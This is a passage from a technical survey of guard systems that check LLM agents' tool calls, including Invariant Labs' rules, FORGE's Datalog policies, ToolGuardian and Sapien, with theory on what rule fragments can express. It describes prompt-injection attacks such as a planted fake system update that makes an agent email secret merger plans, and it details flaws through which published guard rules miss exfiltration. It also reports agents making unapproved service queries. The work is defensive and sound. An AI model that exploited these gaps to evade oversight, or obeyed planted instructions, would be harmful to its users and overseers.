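The paper defines `a -> b` as true when `a` comes before `b` in the trace. The manual calls the arrow a data flow relationship and describes the calls it connects as "consecutive", but the definition allows any number of events in between. One sample trace in Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* has an assistant message between a leaked token and the call the rule is meant to catch.

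Within one conversation, anything that reaches the model before it acts appears earlier in the log than the action. A rule that checks only order, with no detector, therefore misses no flow through the model as long as the log is complete. However, it can raise false alarms, as `leak` would on the note about opening hours. After one confidential read, a rule with `->` blocks every email to an outsider for the rest of the run.

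Such a rule approximates a strict property known in information-flow research as non-interference, which requires that secret data have no effect on what an outsider can observe. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) argues that enforcing non-interference on an agent would amount to forbidding any tool that may write to a public place after any tool that may read a secret one, and calls this too restrictive. The paper's own method tracks and blocks only direct copying of data, a property known as explicit secrecy, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn a little from the agent's choices.

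An Invariant rule can approximate this by testing the outgoing text as well as the earlier output, for example with `any(pii(mail.function.arguments.body))`. The note about opening hours would then pass if it contained no names or addresses. But the rule would miss a salary table that the model had encoded, as in the Slack attack.

Rules that match a tool call when they should match its output can cause false alarms. Several published rules connect two calls, such as a `get_inbox` call and a later `send_email` call. If the model proposes both in one message and the engine orders them as listed, the rule fires even though the model wrote the email before seeing the inbox. It also fires if the inbox call failed and returned nothing. Declaring the first variable as a `ToolOutput` avoids both problems.

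The operator `~>` requires the second event to follow the first directly. The documentation uses it to pair a call with its output. That works when the agent makes one call at a time. When it makes two calls in parallel, the event after the first call may be the second call, so matching each output to its call by identifier is more reliable.

### Recursion and missing events

A named predicate in Invariant's language is an abbreviation. In every documented example, it tests the events passed to it, without declaring variables of its own or referring to itself. The paper's definition of a rule does not include the repeated rounds of evaluation that define recursion in Datalog. Defining `tainted` requires both a variable of its own and a reference to itself, so the language as documented cannot express it.

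Rules about order don't need recursion. If a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c, so a single arrow covers a chain of any length. Recursion matters only when the edges are more selective than order, as in an event graph. Palumbo and colleagues criticise guards that treat context as a linear trace because such guards limit rules about causal dependence, and Invariant's arrow treats context this way. They also call FORGE the first system to apply Datalog to the runtime security of agents. Invariant had named Datalog as a model in 2024, but its rules use only the part of Datalog that matches variables against events.

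Missing events are harder to handle. The language allows negation, and its examples place `not` in front of a function's result, as in `not match(...)`. That negates a test on events already chosen. It does not state that no event of some kind exists, and an attempt to require an approval shows the difference:

```
raise "Email without approval" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (mail: ToolCall)
    mail is tool:send_email
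    not (out is tool:request_approval)
```

Suppose event 8 were an email to Dana, whom event 7 approves. The rule would still fire, because it matches any earlier output that is not an approval, such as the vendor's text at event 3. Nearly every run contains such an output. The Datalog version avoided this by first computing `cleared`, the emails that do have an approval, and then negating that relation.

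An author who needs such a rule has to compute the missing part elsewhere. The application could supply a list of approved recipients at each check, as it supplies `input.username` in the manual's access-control example, or a Python function could search the trace for a matching approval. Both methods move the decisive logic out of the rule and into ordinary code, which anyone auditing the policy also has to read. The `count` block, which sets a minimum and maximum number of matches, might also work if it accepts a maximum of zero, but the documentation gives no example of this.

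### Published rules that fail their own purpose

The release post contains a rule meant to catch emails to outside addresses after the agent has read the inbox. Its pattern for the recipient is `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`. In a regular expression, square brackets stand for a single character, and `^` at the start means any character except those listed. The pattern therefore matches any address whose first character after the @ is not a dot, a dollar sign or one of the letters o, u, r, c, m, p, a, n and y. An email to gmail.com triggers the rule because g is not on the list, but emails to mail.com, attacker.com or Pat's address at outside.example do not. An email to staff at eu.ourcompany.com would also trigger it. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, the project description for version 0.3.5 of the package, still presents this rule as its first example.

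Another part of the same release post has a working version of the rule, the `(?!...)` form used above. This version can still miss an outside recipient if the email tool accepts several addresses in one string. For example, "pat@outside.example, dana@ourcompany.com" ends in the company's domain, so the rule does not fire.

The workshop paper's rule on personal data has a more basic error. It should stop the agent from emailing anyone after reading a document with personal data, unless the recipient owns the document. But its last condition, `output.owner == call.recipient`, is true exactly when the email is permitted. The rule also lacks an arrow and uses `output` and `call2` without declaring them. With those fixed and `!=` in place of `==`, it would correctly fire when an agent that had read both Ann's and Ben's files emailed Ann, because Ben's file and the email satisfy every condition.

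Other published examples have similar faults:

| Published by | Purpose | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues | Refuse code that uses pickle, a file format that can run hidden commands, after a visit to an unsafe site | Whether the address starts with `trusted.com/`, so the rule singles out the trusted site |
| Balunović and colleagues | Keep OpenAI keys out of files pushed to GitHub | Whether the file's text matches `sk-.*` |
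| Invariant Labs | Allow email only to company.com | Whether the address starts with something that fits `.*@company.com`, which admits pat@company.com.attacker.example |
| Invariant Labs | Forbid links to example.com | Whether the message starts with any web address at all |
| Invariant Labs | Forbid email to anyone but Peter | Whether a message mentions Peter, Alice or John |

Three of these faults come from `match`, which wraps a Python function that looks for the pattern only at the start of the text. The GitHub rule therefore finds a key at the very top of a file but misses one on the second line. Searching the whole file with the language's `find` function would produce false matches, because "task-list" also contains "sk-". The pickle rule's pattern would also rarely match, because it is anchored to `trusted.com/` and web addresses normally start with `https://`.

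The *Reference for Rule Writing* gives one sample trace for each rule, and every sample breaks its rule. A rule that fires too often would still pass a test on its sample, as would one that misses other forms of the same violation. Testing the release post's rule would require at least one address at mail.com and one at eu.ourcompany.com.

### What the formal guarantee covers

Balunović and colleagues claim that when the analyzer declares an action safe, it formally guarantees that the action breaks none of the policy's rules. A trace is finite and the engine tries every assignment of events to variables, so if no assignment satisfies a rule's conditions, the trace does not violate that rule. Any correct database engine gives the same assurance when a query returns no rows. The company's post on the paper accordingly defines a provably secure agent as one that satisfies the rules in its policy.

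The assurance is strongest for rules that test only tool names and order. The Slack rule holds for any injected text, including new kinds of injection, because it never examines the text. However, it matches only when the argument `link_preview` is true, so the attack works again if the tool shows previews by default and the model omits the argument.

When a rule uses a detector, the guarantee is only that the detector did not flag the text, and in the paper's own experiment a detector failed on one of the attacks that the rules are meant to stop. The guarantee also assumes a single sequence of events, and Balunović and colleagues leave agents that work in parallel or in hierarchies to future work. Nor does it cover mistakes in the policy itself, so an engine could evaluate the reversed rule on personal data perfectly and still enforce the wrong policy.

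The paper relies on case studies for evidence and does not report how many attacks the rules stop on a benchmark or how many harmless tasks they interrupt.

### Reception and present state

Developers adopted the analyzer in a few places. OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents, includes a security class called `InvariantAnalyzer` that accepts a policy. For web browsing, one of its functions checks whether the user's task suits a browsing agent, and another checks the text the agent is about to type into a form. *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI*, a commentary from April 2025, praised the new release and called its control of data flow "the most powerful capability". The founders' announcement on Hacker News had one point and no comments when someone copied the page.

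Researchers have been less enthusiastic. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a rival system for checking tool calls, describes Invariant's product as pattern matching whose coverage and precision depend on the user's policy. The errors in the company's own examples support that judgement.

Since the purchase, work has moved to another Invariant product, mcp-scan, which checks MCP connections for security flaws. In November 2025, Invariant Labs' GitHub page listed mcp-scan with 1,235 stars and an update that month, while the guardrails repository had 359 stars and was last updated on 28 July. By June 2026, SourcePulse's *invariant* listed the guardrails repository with 413 stars, a last commit about three months earlier and no pull requests in the preceding 30 days. The code is still available under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the reference for the rule language is now part of mcp-scan's documentation.

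## Recursive Datalog policies in FORGE

Before each action that an agent proposes, FORGE evaluates policies written in full Datalog, with recursion and stratified negation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes the current version. An earlier version circulated as Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems (PCAS). FORGE leaves an application's agents unchanged, and its rules use the event graph to trace influence from one agent to another.

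### The taint rules, line by line

One of FORGE's policies, toxic flow, refuses email to outsiders once an agent has taken in both untrusted text and sensitive data. In relations like those of the office assistant, it reads:

```
depends(E, D) :- edge(D, E).
depends(E, D) :- depends(E, M), edge(D, M).

tainted(E) :- file_output(E, F), untrusted_file(F).
tainted(E) :- depends(E, D), tainted(D).

secret(E) :- file_output(E, F), sensitive(F).
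secret(E) :- depends(E, D), secret(D).

deny(A) :- candidate(A), recipient(A, R), external(R),
           current(A, E), tainted(E), secret(E).
```

The first two lines define dependency. `edge(D, E)` records that event D may have influenced event E directly. The second line extends a known dependency by one more edge, so `depends` links each event to everything upstream of it. The next two lines are the recursive taint rule shown earlier, starting from the output of an untrusted file, and the `secret` pair tracks data from sensitive files in the same way. In the last rule, `current(A, E)` identifies E as the latest message in the agent's conversation when it proposed action A. If that message is marked both tainted and secret and the email has an outside recipient, the rule derives a denial.

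In the example run, event 3 is tainted because vendor.txt comes from outside, and event 5 is secret because it holds the salary table. Event 6, the request for approval, depends on both, and event 7 depends on event 6. Event 7 contains only the word "approved", but it carries both marks because they record what may have influenced an event. It is the current message when the agent proposes the email to Pat, so the rules derive `deny(8)`. An email to Dana would pass because she is not external.

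The taint rule's recursion is redundant. `depends` already covers chains of any length, so the rule could look for an untrusted read directly among an event's dependencies.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

When an agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it and collects the facts that the rules need: the tool and its arguments, the agent's identity and role, and outside information such as a recipient's clearance. It then waits until the event graph is up to date. Otherwise, the rules could run before the edge from a newly read file arrives and allow an email that they should deny. FORGE then evaluates the policy for that one action. A matching deny rule overrides any allow rule. If only an allow rule matches, the action runs. If neither kind matches, a default applies.

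In the formal definition the default is refusal:

```
authorized(A) :- candidate(A), allow(A), not deny(A).
```

Neither `allow` nor `deny` refers to the other, so the engine can finish both before it evaluates this rule. A policy author can reverse the default by adding a rule that allows everything. SASY's *Policy Walkthrough*, from the project's demonstration site, starts with such a rule, so its more specific allow rules have no effect.

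Negation also lets a policy require that something has happened. Palumbo's team applied FORGE to Copilot Chat, a coding agent in the VS Code editor, with a rule that the agent may publish its code only if a security scan has passed since each edit:

```
covered(E) :- edit(E), scan_passed(S), depends(S, E).
uncovered(E) :- edit(E), not covered(E).
deny(A) :- push(A), uncovered(E).
```

A scan that ran before an edit does not depend on that edit, so it does not cover it. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input. FORGE blocked the agent from publishing the code, the scan found the vulnerability, and the agent fixed it and tried to publish again.

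### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee has two conditions. Complete mediation means that every action passes through the monitor. Faithful observation means that the facts in the database, including the edges of the graph, are correct and complete for the rules that use them. If both hold, only actions that the policy allows can run, whatever the model does and whatever text an attacker plants. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues conclude from their study of logs that reliable provenance is a prerequisite for enforcing rules about history.

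The threat model excludes attacks on FORGE, the operating system or the network, and attacks through channels that bypass the wrappers. It also excludes text that triggers no action. For example, in one AgentDojo attack, an attacker plants an instruction for a travel assistant to recommend a certain hotel in its final answer, so there is no tool call for the monitor to block.

The guarantee also covers only the policy as written, which may not match what its author meant. The airline policy in τ²-bench allows only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog version has no rule for this. Of the turns with tool calls, 34.0% had more than one when FORGE was running, compared with 34.5% without it. The Datalog rule that requires the customer's confirmation before a change accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and does not tie it to a reservation. A customer who confirms one change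 therefore also satisfies the rule for the next, just as a loose approval rule would have let Dana's approval clear the email to Pat.

Rules can also call outside functions, including language models. Palumbo and colleagues set up a personal assistant that may tell a manager when its user is free but not why the user is busy. A language model checks each reply for reasons such as medical appointments. Datalog handles the model's judgment deterministically, but that judgment can be wrong, and failing to catch one mention of an appointment would breach the user's privacy.

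### When recursion matters

When a single agent receives its whole history at every model call, as in the office assistant's run, every earlier event is already a direct dependency. Recursion therefore adds nothing, so a rule that checks for a sensitive output upstream of an email gives the same result as a rule with Invariant's `->`.

Suppose instead that the application drops the salary table from the model's context before the agent proposes the email. Event 8 no longer has a direct edge from event 5. But the agent wrote event 6 while the table was in its context, so if event 6 is still in context, a path runs from 5 through 6 to 8. A recursive rule finds this path, which a rule that checks only direct edges misses. The arrow also catches the email if the guard has the full log.

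The recursive rule and the arrow give different results only when the application drops the table and everything the agent produced after reading it. The graph then has no path from 5 to 8, so FORGE allows the email, while the arrow still blocks it. Allowing it is correct as long as the agent kept no other copy of the table. If the agent had saved the table in a note on disk, it could read the note later without creating an edge, unless the wrappers connected the write to the read.

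The same separation arises between agents with their own contexts, such as the payroll and customer-service agents described earlier. There it can work against a rule that grants permission. In MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses the side effects of drugs, one agent must obtain approval before it queries a service of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rule should not accept an approval from an earlier session, even if there is a path to it. It therefore follows only the edges inside the agent's current session:

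```
own(E, D) :- edge(D, E), session(E, S), session(D, S).
own(E, D) :- own(E, M), edge(D, M), session(M, S), session(D, S).
```

Palumbo's team cites such rules as an advantage over Rego, which has a built-in function for finding reachable nodes in a graph but no general recursion. That function is enough for this example, because a Rego policy could first remove the edges between sessions and then call it.

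### Security and task results

The smallest experiment used GPT-4.1-mini as an assistant with access to classified files. The user asked for a summary of a company's conflicts of interest, and the company's file contained a fake system update ordering the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in 5 of 5 trials. With FORGE, it sent them in 0 of 5 under each of three configurations, and it completed a harmless email task every time. Only one configuration used the toxic-flow rules. The other two compared the agent's clearance with that of the file or the recipient, which requires neither recursion nor history, so this result provides little evidence about the value of the graph.

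On τ²-bench, the team ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every agent had the written policy in its prompt, and half the runs also had FORGE. With FORGE, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The whole airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE refused at least one call. Success in those rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%.

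The earlier PCAS version reported a much larger gain, from 48% to 93%, but on six tasks the team chose because they tend to provoke violations. The gain also does not require a graph or Datalog. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports higher task success from small Python checks on tool arguments and database state.

Task success also understates the violations, because τ²-bench mostly scores the final state of the database. In 17 of the retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up product data a total of 32 times before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

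In MALADE, agents without FORGE made 40 unapproved queries to the FDA service in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The agent got approval by calling a tool itself, and the refusal message included an instruction to keep calling until it succeeded. The experiment therefore tested whether approval came before the query, not whether anyone with authority had given it.

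The AgentDojo evaluation of FORGE covered a wider range of attacks, using GPT-4o and 949 attacked runs in each of five sweeps. The table covers configurations that repeat the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. This prompting defence alone cut attack success from 25.2% to 14.1%.

| Runtime policy | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
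|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| Data provenance | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

The information-flow policy comes from FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and blocks any consequential call once untrusted text is in the context. FORGE's own provenance policy checks individual arguments. It allows an email if the address came from the user's request or a trusted record, even when the context contains untrusted text. With this policy, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks as with the information-flow policy, at about the same level of security, but its completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with prompting alone.

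The finer policy needs many more rules. When a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, for example, the request contains no file name, so the policy finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. If the agent lists the files again after deleting the right one, the next-largest file would qualify for deletion, so another rule blocks the call if any listing in the context has a different largest file.

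The benchmark counted 43 attacks as successful under the provenance policy. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked the harmful Slack calls, but the benchmark counted the attempts as successes. The other ten involved hotel recommendations.

### Latency

Much of the time FORGE adds comes from refused calls, because each one sends the agent back to its model for another attempt. The classified-file scenarios took 5.3 seconds on average without FORGE and 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with it. MALADE's mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, or 13%, and its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per trial. Palumbo and colleagues report a 19% to 38% increase in time across τ²-bench and MALADE, which is inconsistent with the 13% for MALADE. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy made runs about 30% longer.

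### Translating written policies

The PCAS team wrote its Datalog rules with the help of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and reviewed them by hand. The current version adds a pipeline in which a language model drafts the rules. Yu and colleagues describe its safeguards as manual review, coverage checks that test whether each clause has a rule, and entailment checks that test whether each rule follows from its clause.

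The pipeline first splits the policy into numbered requirements and links every rule to one of them, which exposes unmatched requirements and rules. A model that has not seen the original wording then describes each rule in English, and the pipeline compares the description with the requirement. It also checks the rules' assumptions about message roles and result fields against recorded runs, to catch wrong names like the one that disabled NOMOS's Slack rule. Finally, a language model judges each proposed action in the recorded runs against the written policy, and the pipeline revises the rules until they agree with the judge, except where a disagreement turns out to be a labelling error.

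Palumbo's team ran the pipeline five times on the airline policy and tested each translated policy in 15 trials on three new tasks. The handwritten policy passed all 15. Two of the translated policies matched it, and the other three passed 14, 13 and 10, although all five had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. Seven of the eight failures were wrongly refused cancellations on a single task. The main error was requiring a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, when the written policy requires one only if the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded runs contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge labeled all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would also have agreed with the judge on these. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so a shared misreading would not have produced a disagreement.

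A hand-checked translation can have gaps too. SASY translates a short airline policy clause by clause and tests it on 12 cases. The printed rules require the agent to look up "reservation details" before it cancels, but they do not include the reservation number. Suppose a silver member has two reservations, only one of them insured. If the agent looks up the insured one and then cancels the other, the look-up rule is satisfied, no fact shows that the canceled reservation lacked insurance, and the default allows the cancellation. The 12 cases miss this because each involves only one reservation. FORGE's τ²-bench policy avoids the error by including the reservation number in its conditions.

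Because the policy is a Datalog program, its author can also analyse it without running an agent to find contradictory or redundant rules and the conditions under which a given action would be allowed. A redundancy check would flag SASY's unused allow rules.

### Precedents and ToolGuardian

Palumbo's team calls FORGE the first policy-enforcement framework to support both multiple agents and recursive queries. Invariant's Datalog-inspired language has no recursion, so it doesn't contradict this claim, but the idea of running Datalog-like rules over agent traces is older than FORGE. Invariant Labs advertised "data flow analysis" in 2024, and the PCAS version credits the company with the toxic-flow policy. Rego also descends from Datalog, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes using it to list data that violates the expected state of a system.

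*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) makes a similar claim for answer set programming (ASP). ASP rules look like Datalog rules, but ASP permits circular negation, so a program can have several solutions, called answer sets, or none. The circular pair of `allow` and `deny` rules shown earlier has two. A program with stratified negation has exactly one, which matches Datalog's result. ToolGuardian runs its rules on the ASP solver Clingo, first to vet a tool before anyone uses it and then to check each call against the current task. For instance, it can refuse a database query followed by an update to an outside GitHub project, even though each tool is acceptable on its own.

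In vetting, the ASP rules classified 14 of 16 tools correctly from their descriptions, system calls and observed effects. Adding source-code analysis reduced this to 13, because it revealed powerful features in harmless administrative tools. At runtime the rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but so did a Python program and a language model given the same facts and detailed instructions. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score is unsurprising. In a more informative test, the Python program ran without its checks on combinations of calls. It still classified all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but only four of the eight with several steps.

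## What order, recursion and negation let rules express

Invariant's documented language cannot define `tainted` or require an earlier approval, but FORGE's Datalog can do both. For several restricted forms of Datalog, called fragments, logicians and database theorists have proved which properties of a sequence the rules can express. A policy author can use these proofs to avoid trying to write a rule that a fragment cannot express.

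Most of the theorems concern words, which are finite sequences of letters from a fixed alphabet. A trace becomes a word if we replace each event with a letter for its kind, such as `email` or `approval`, and drop everything else. Rules over a word can use a one-column relation for each letter, the order `P < Q`, the relation `next(P, Q)` for neighbouring events, and `first` and `last` for its two ends.

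The table compares four fragments, from weakest to strongest. A toggle in the table is a call to an imagined tool that turns the office assistant's outgoing mail filter off if it is on, and on if it is off.

| Rules may use | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Order and shared variables | An email after a sensitive read | An email with no earlier approval |
| Negation as well, but no recursion | An email with no earlier approval | An email after an odd number of toggles |
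| Recursion through one-column relations | An email after an odd number of toggles | More emails than approvals |
| Recursion and stratified negation without restriction | More emails than approvals | Some problems that need more than polynomial time |

### Patterns of events in order

The `leak` rule combines positive conditions with `<` and shared variables. Theorists call such rules existential because they hold whenever suitable events exist. Krötzsch (2016) notes in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog* that Datalog without recursion or negation expresses exactly what a list of such patterns can, although rules that build on one another may be exponentially shorter than the list.

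Existential rules cannot report exactly the emails that have no earlier approval. If they could, they would find a match in a trace with a request followed by an email. Inserting an approval between the two events keeps the original events in the same order, so the same match still satisfies every condition and the rules report a run that complied with the policy.

Adding facts never removes an answer from a Datalog program without negation, even a recursive one. Krötzsch derives this from a more general theorem. If replacing some values with others keeps every input fact true, it also keeps every derived fact true. Suppose a rule permits a payment after two different people, Ann and Ben, approve it. If Ann replaces Ben everywhere, the rule must still permit the payment, although Ann is now the only approver. Pure Datalog therefore cannot require two distinct approvers. Practical engines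 supply the comparison `!=`, which the theorem does not cover.

### Absence and Kamp's theorem

Non-recursive rules with stratified negation have the same expressive power as first-order logic, which combines "and", "or" and "not" with "there is an event" and "for every event". For example, without the join on the recipient, the office assistant's query for unapproved emails selects each event s that satisfies `email(s) and not exists p (approval(p) and p < s)`. Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses operators that refer to positions before or after the current one instead of variables for events, so the condition becomes `email and not once approval`.

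Kamp's theorem shows that this agreement is general. On a sequence, LTL with `until` and `since` can express every condition that first-order logic can express with `<` and the letters. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (2014) gives a short proof for time modelled as the natural or the real numbers. For finite traces, De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* relies on a later version that needs no past operators such as `since`. For example, a run breaks the approval rule if it satisfies `(not approval) until email`, which uses no past operator.

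Translating LTL into first-order logic is easy. For example, `A until B` holds at position x if B holds at some position y ≥ x and A holds at every position from x up to but not including y. The reverse translation is surprising because a first-order formula can compare many positions at once, while an LTL formula has only one current position.

The operator `since` suits policies about work that has become out of date. The rule that an agent may publish its code only if no edit has happened since the last scan is, for each `push`, `(not edit) since scan`. In Datalog it takes two layers of negation:

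```
outdated(S, A) :- scan(S), edit(E), push(A), S < E, E < A.
fresh(A) :- scan(S), push(A), S < A, not outdated(S, A).
stale(A) :- push(A), not fresh(A).
```

At least two recent languages for agents have first-order foundations. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines the meaning of its rules by translating them into first-order logic with comparisons on numbers and text. *AgentLTL* (2026) adds variables to LTL for tool arguments, file names and other observed values. Its example rule that every opened file must eventually be closed needs such a variable, because closing one file must not count as closing another. Kamp's theorem does not cover these additions, because it assumes that each event carries only letters.

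First-order logic cannot express that the mail filter is off after an odd number of toggles. The proof uses a game played on two runs, one with an even number of toggles and one with an odd number. In each round, a challenger picks an event in either run and a responder picks one in the other. The responder wins if the chosen events are in the same order in both runs. If each run has at least 2^q toggles, the responder can win a game of q rounds by keeping every gap between chosen events either equally long in both runs or long enough in both that the remaining rounds cannot reveal the difference. Therefore, no formula with q nested quantifiers distinguishes the two runs. For example, no formula with three nested quantifiers distinguishes eight toggles from nine.

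Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) describe an algebraic test for the same boundary. The test combines Kamp's theorem with results of McNaughton and Schützenberger. A regular property, meaning one that a finite automaton can check, is first-order exactly when its algebra contains no cycle that repeated events go round. A toggle produces such a cycle because a second toggle undoes the first.

If the log recorded `filter_on` and `filter_off` as separate events, a first-order rule could look for an email after a `filter_off` with no `filter_on` in between. Policy authors therefore do not need a recursive rule if the converter records the filter's resulting state instead of the switch.

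### Recursion over a sequence

Monadic Datalog allows recursion but requires every derived relation to have a single column. That is enough for the toggles:

```
even(P) :- first(P), other(P).
odd(P) :- first(P), toggle(P).
odd(Q) :- next(P, Q), even(P), toggle(Q).
even(Q) :- next(P, Q), odd(P), toggle(Q).
even(Q) :- next(P, Q), even(P), other(Q).
odd(Q) :- next(P, Q), odd(P), other(Q).
unfiltered(S) :- email(S), odd(S).
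```

Here `other` marks every event that is not a toggle. For a run with a request at position 1, toggles at 2, 3 and 4, and an email at 5, the rules derive `even(1)`, `odd(2)`, `even(3)`, `odd(4)` and `odd(5)`, and then `unfiltered(5)`.

The program is a finite automaton with two states. An automaton processes a word one letter at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts or rejects the word according to its final state. Any automaton can be written as a monadic program in the same way, with one relation for each state and one rule for each transition.

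On words, monadic Datalog can express no more than finite automata can check. In *Monadic Datalog and the Expressive Power of Languages for Web Information Extraction*, Gottlob and Koch proved that monadic Datalog on trees, such as web pages, has exactly the power of monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with statements about sets of positions. A word is a tree in which each node has at most one child, so the result also covers words. To translate a monadic program into the logic, they state that an event belongs to the answer if it belongs to it under every choice of sets that makes all the rules true. This works because the program's result is the smallest of those choices. On words, monadic second-order logic expresses exactly the properties that regular expressions and finite automata can check, a classical result that De Giacomo and Vardi recount.

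Monadic Datalog can express absence without `not`. A relation for "no approval so far" can start at the first event and extend along `next` for as long as the events are not approvals. This does not contradict the argument about inserted events, because inserting an event between two neighbours removes the `next` fact that joined them, so the new database does not contain all the old facts. Appending an event to the end keeps every old fact except `last`.

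The `last` marker affects what rules can express. *Monadic Datalog Containment on Trees* (2014) reports that monadic Datalog on trees becomes strictly weaker if the input lacks any one of the markers for the root, leaves or last siblings. In a trace, a rule that reports finished runs without a closing summary has to recognise the end of a run. If the rule is applied before the last event has occurred, some of its verdicts would have to be withdrawn later.

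Adding regular expressions to LTL can give it the same expressive power. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) notes that deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula is as hard for the extended logic as for plain LTL.

Finite automata cannot enforce single-use approvals, a policy under which a run may never contain more emails than approvals. Suppose an automaton with k states could. Of the k + 1 runs that consist of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k approvals, two must lead to the same state, because there are only k states. If both continue with as many emails as there are approvals in the run with more approvals, the automaton must accept both or reject both, although only that run has enough approvals.

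### What joins add to an automaton

A word records that an approval occurred, but not whom it was for. To tie approvals to recipients, an automaton would need a separate letter for each address and a separate state for each set of approved addresses. With 20 addresses, that is more than a million states, and if the number of addresses is unlimited, no finite automaton can do it. The office assistant's approval query ties approvals to recipients with the shared variable `A` and no recursion.

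Gottlob and Koch extend their results to infinite alphabets, provided that rules refer to each letter separately and never treat letters as values. Such a rule can mention Dana's address but cannot require two events to carry the same address. The ordering of the fragments therefore holds for words, but once events carry data, a non-recursive rule with a join can express a policy that no finite automaton can enforce.

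Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, keep the automaton and attach values to its states. For each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls that can store a call's result in a variable and check later arguments against it. The enforcer then tracks pairs of automaton states and stored values.

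In one example, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from the firm Acme to accounting and answer a question from Bob. Each task needs an inbox search, and the policy fixes neither the search terms nor the order of the searches. After two searches, the enforcer holds two pairs, one for each way of matching the results to the tasks. The agent then proposes to forward an email. Only one pair includes that email as an Acme invoice, so the enforcer allows the call and drops the other pair. In Datalog, each pair would be a row with a column for each stored value, so the relation would no longer be monadic.

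Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely. Across four models, the policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 AgentDojo attack cases, whereas a list of allowed tools for each task blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the policies blocked 64.6% of 212 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the allowed-tools list blocked 32.4%. An allowed-tools list ignores arguments, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from stored data rather than from order or simple argument checks. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents.

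### Full Datalog and polynomial time

Full stratified Datalog can express the policy on single-use approvals by using positions as numbers. In these rules, `other` marks events that are neither emails nor approvals, the run begins with such an event, and position 1 stands for zero unused approvals, position 2 for one, and so on:

```
spare(P, P) :- first(P).
spare(Q, Y) :- next(P, Q), approval(Q), spare(P, X), next(X, Y).
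spare(Q, X) :- next(P, Q), email(Q), spare(P, Y), next(X, Y).
spare(Q, X) :- next(P, Q), other(Q), spare(P, X).
overdrawn(Q) :- next(P, Q), email(Q), spare(P, X), first(X).
```

In a run with a request at position 1, approvals at 2 and 3, and emails at 4, 5 and 6, the rules derive `spare(3, 3)` after the second approval, which means two approvals are unused. The emails at 4 and 5 use them up, leaving `spare(5, 1)`. No approval remains for the email at 6, so the last rule derives `overdrawn(6)`.

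The same trick supports a much more general theorem. A yes-or-no query is computable in polynomial time if some program can answer it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Krötzsch states that Datalog rules can express exactly these queries if all the values are ordered and the rules may negate input relations. Stratified Datalog includes these rules and is computable in polynomial time, so on ordered data it also expresses exactly these queries.

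*Fixed-Point Definability and Polynomial Time on Chordal Graphs and Line Graphs* (2010) credits the result to Immerman and Vardi, who independently proved it in 1982 for a logic with recursive definitions. *Complexity of Arithmetic in Warded Datalog+-* (2022) credits the Datalog version to Papadimitriou and to Blass and Gurevich.

Half of a proof in *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, 2019) shows that Datalog never needs more than polynomial time. If a program has p relations with at most t columns each, and the trace and program together supply n + c values, there are at most p(n + c)^t possible facts. Every round of evaluation except the last adds at least one new fact, and each round takes polynomial time.

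The other half starts from any polynomial-time computation and builds Datalog rules that simulate it. The computation runs on a Turing machine, a simple model computer with a tape of cells, a read-write head and a finite set of states. The rules need enough numbers to label every step and every cell, and they get them by using several positions as the digits of one number. With two digits, these rules count from one pair of positions to the next:

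```
next2(A, B, A, C) :- event(A, _, _), next(B, C).
next2(A, B, C, D) :- next(A, C), last(B), first(D).
```

When the right-hand digit reaches the last position, the second rule carries by returning it to the first and moving the left-hand digit up by one. The eight events of the example run give 64 pairs, and d digits give 8^d combinations. If the machine needs at most n^d − 1 steps on inputs of size n, d digits are enough.

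Three kinds of relation record the machine's state at each step, the cell under its head and the symbol in each cell. Each instruction of the machine becomes a few rules. For "in state s, replace symbol x by y", one of them is:

```
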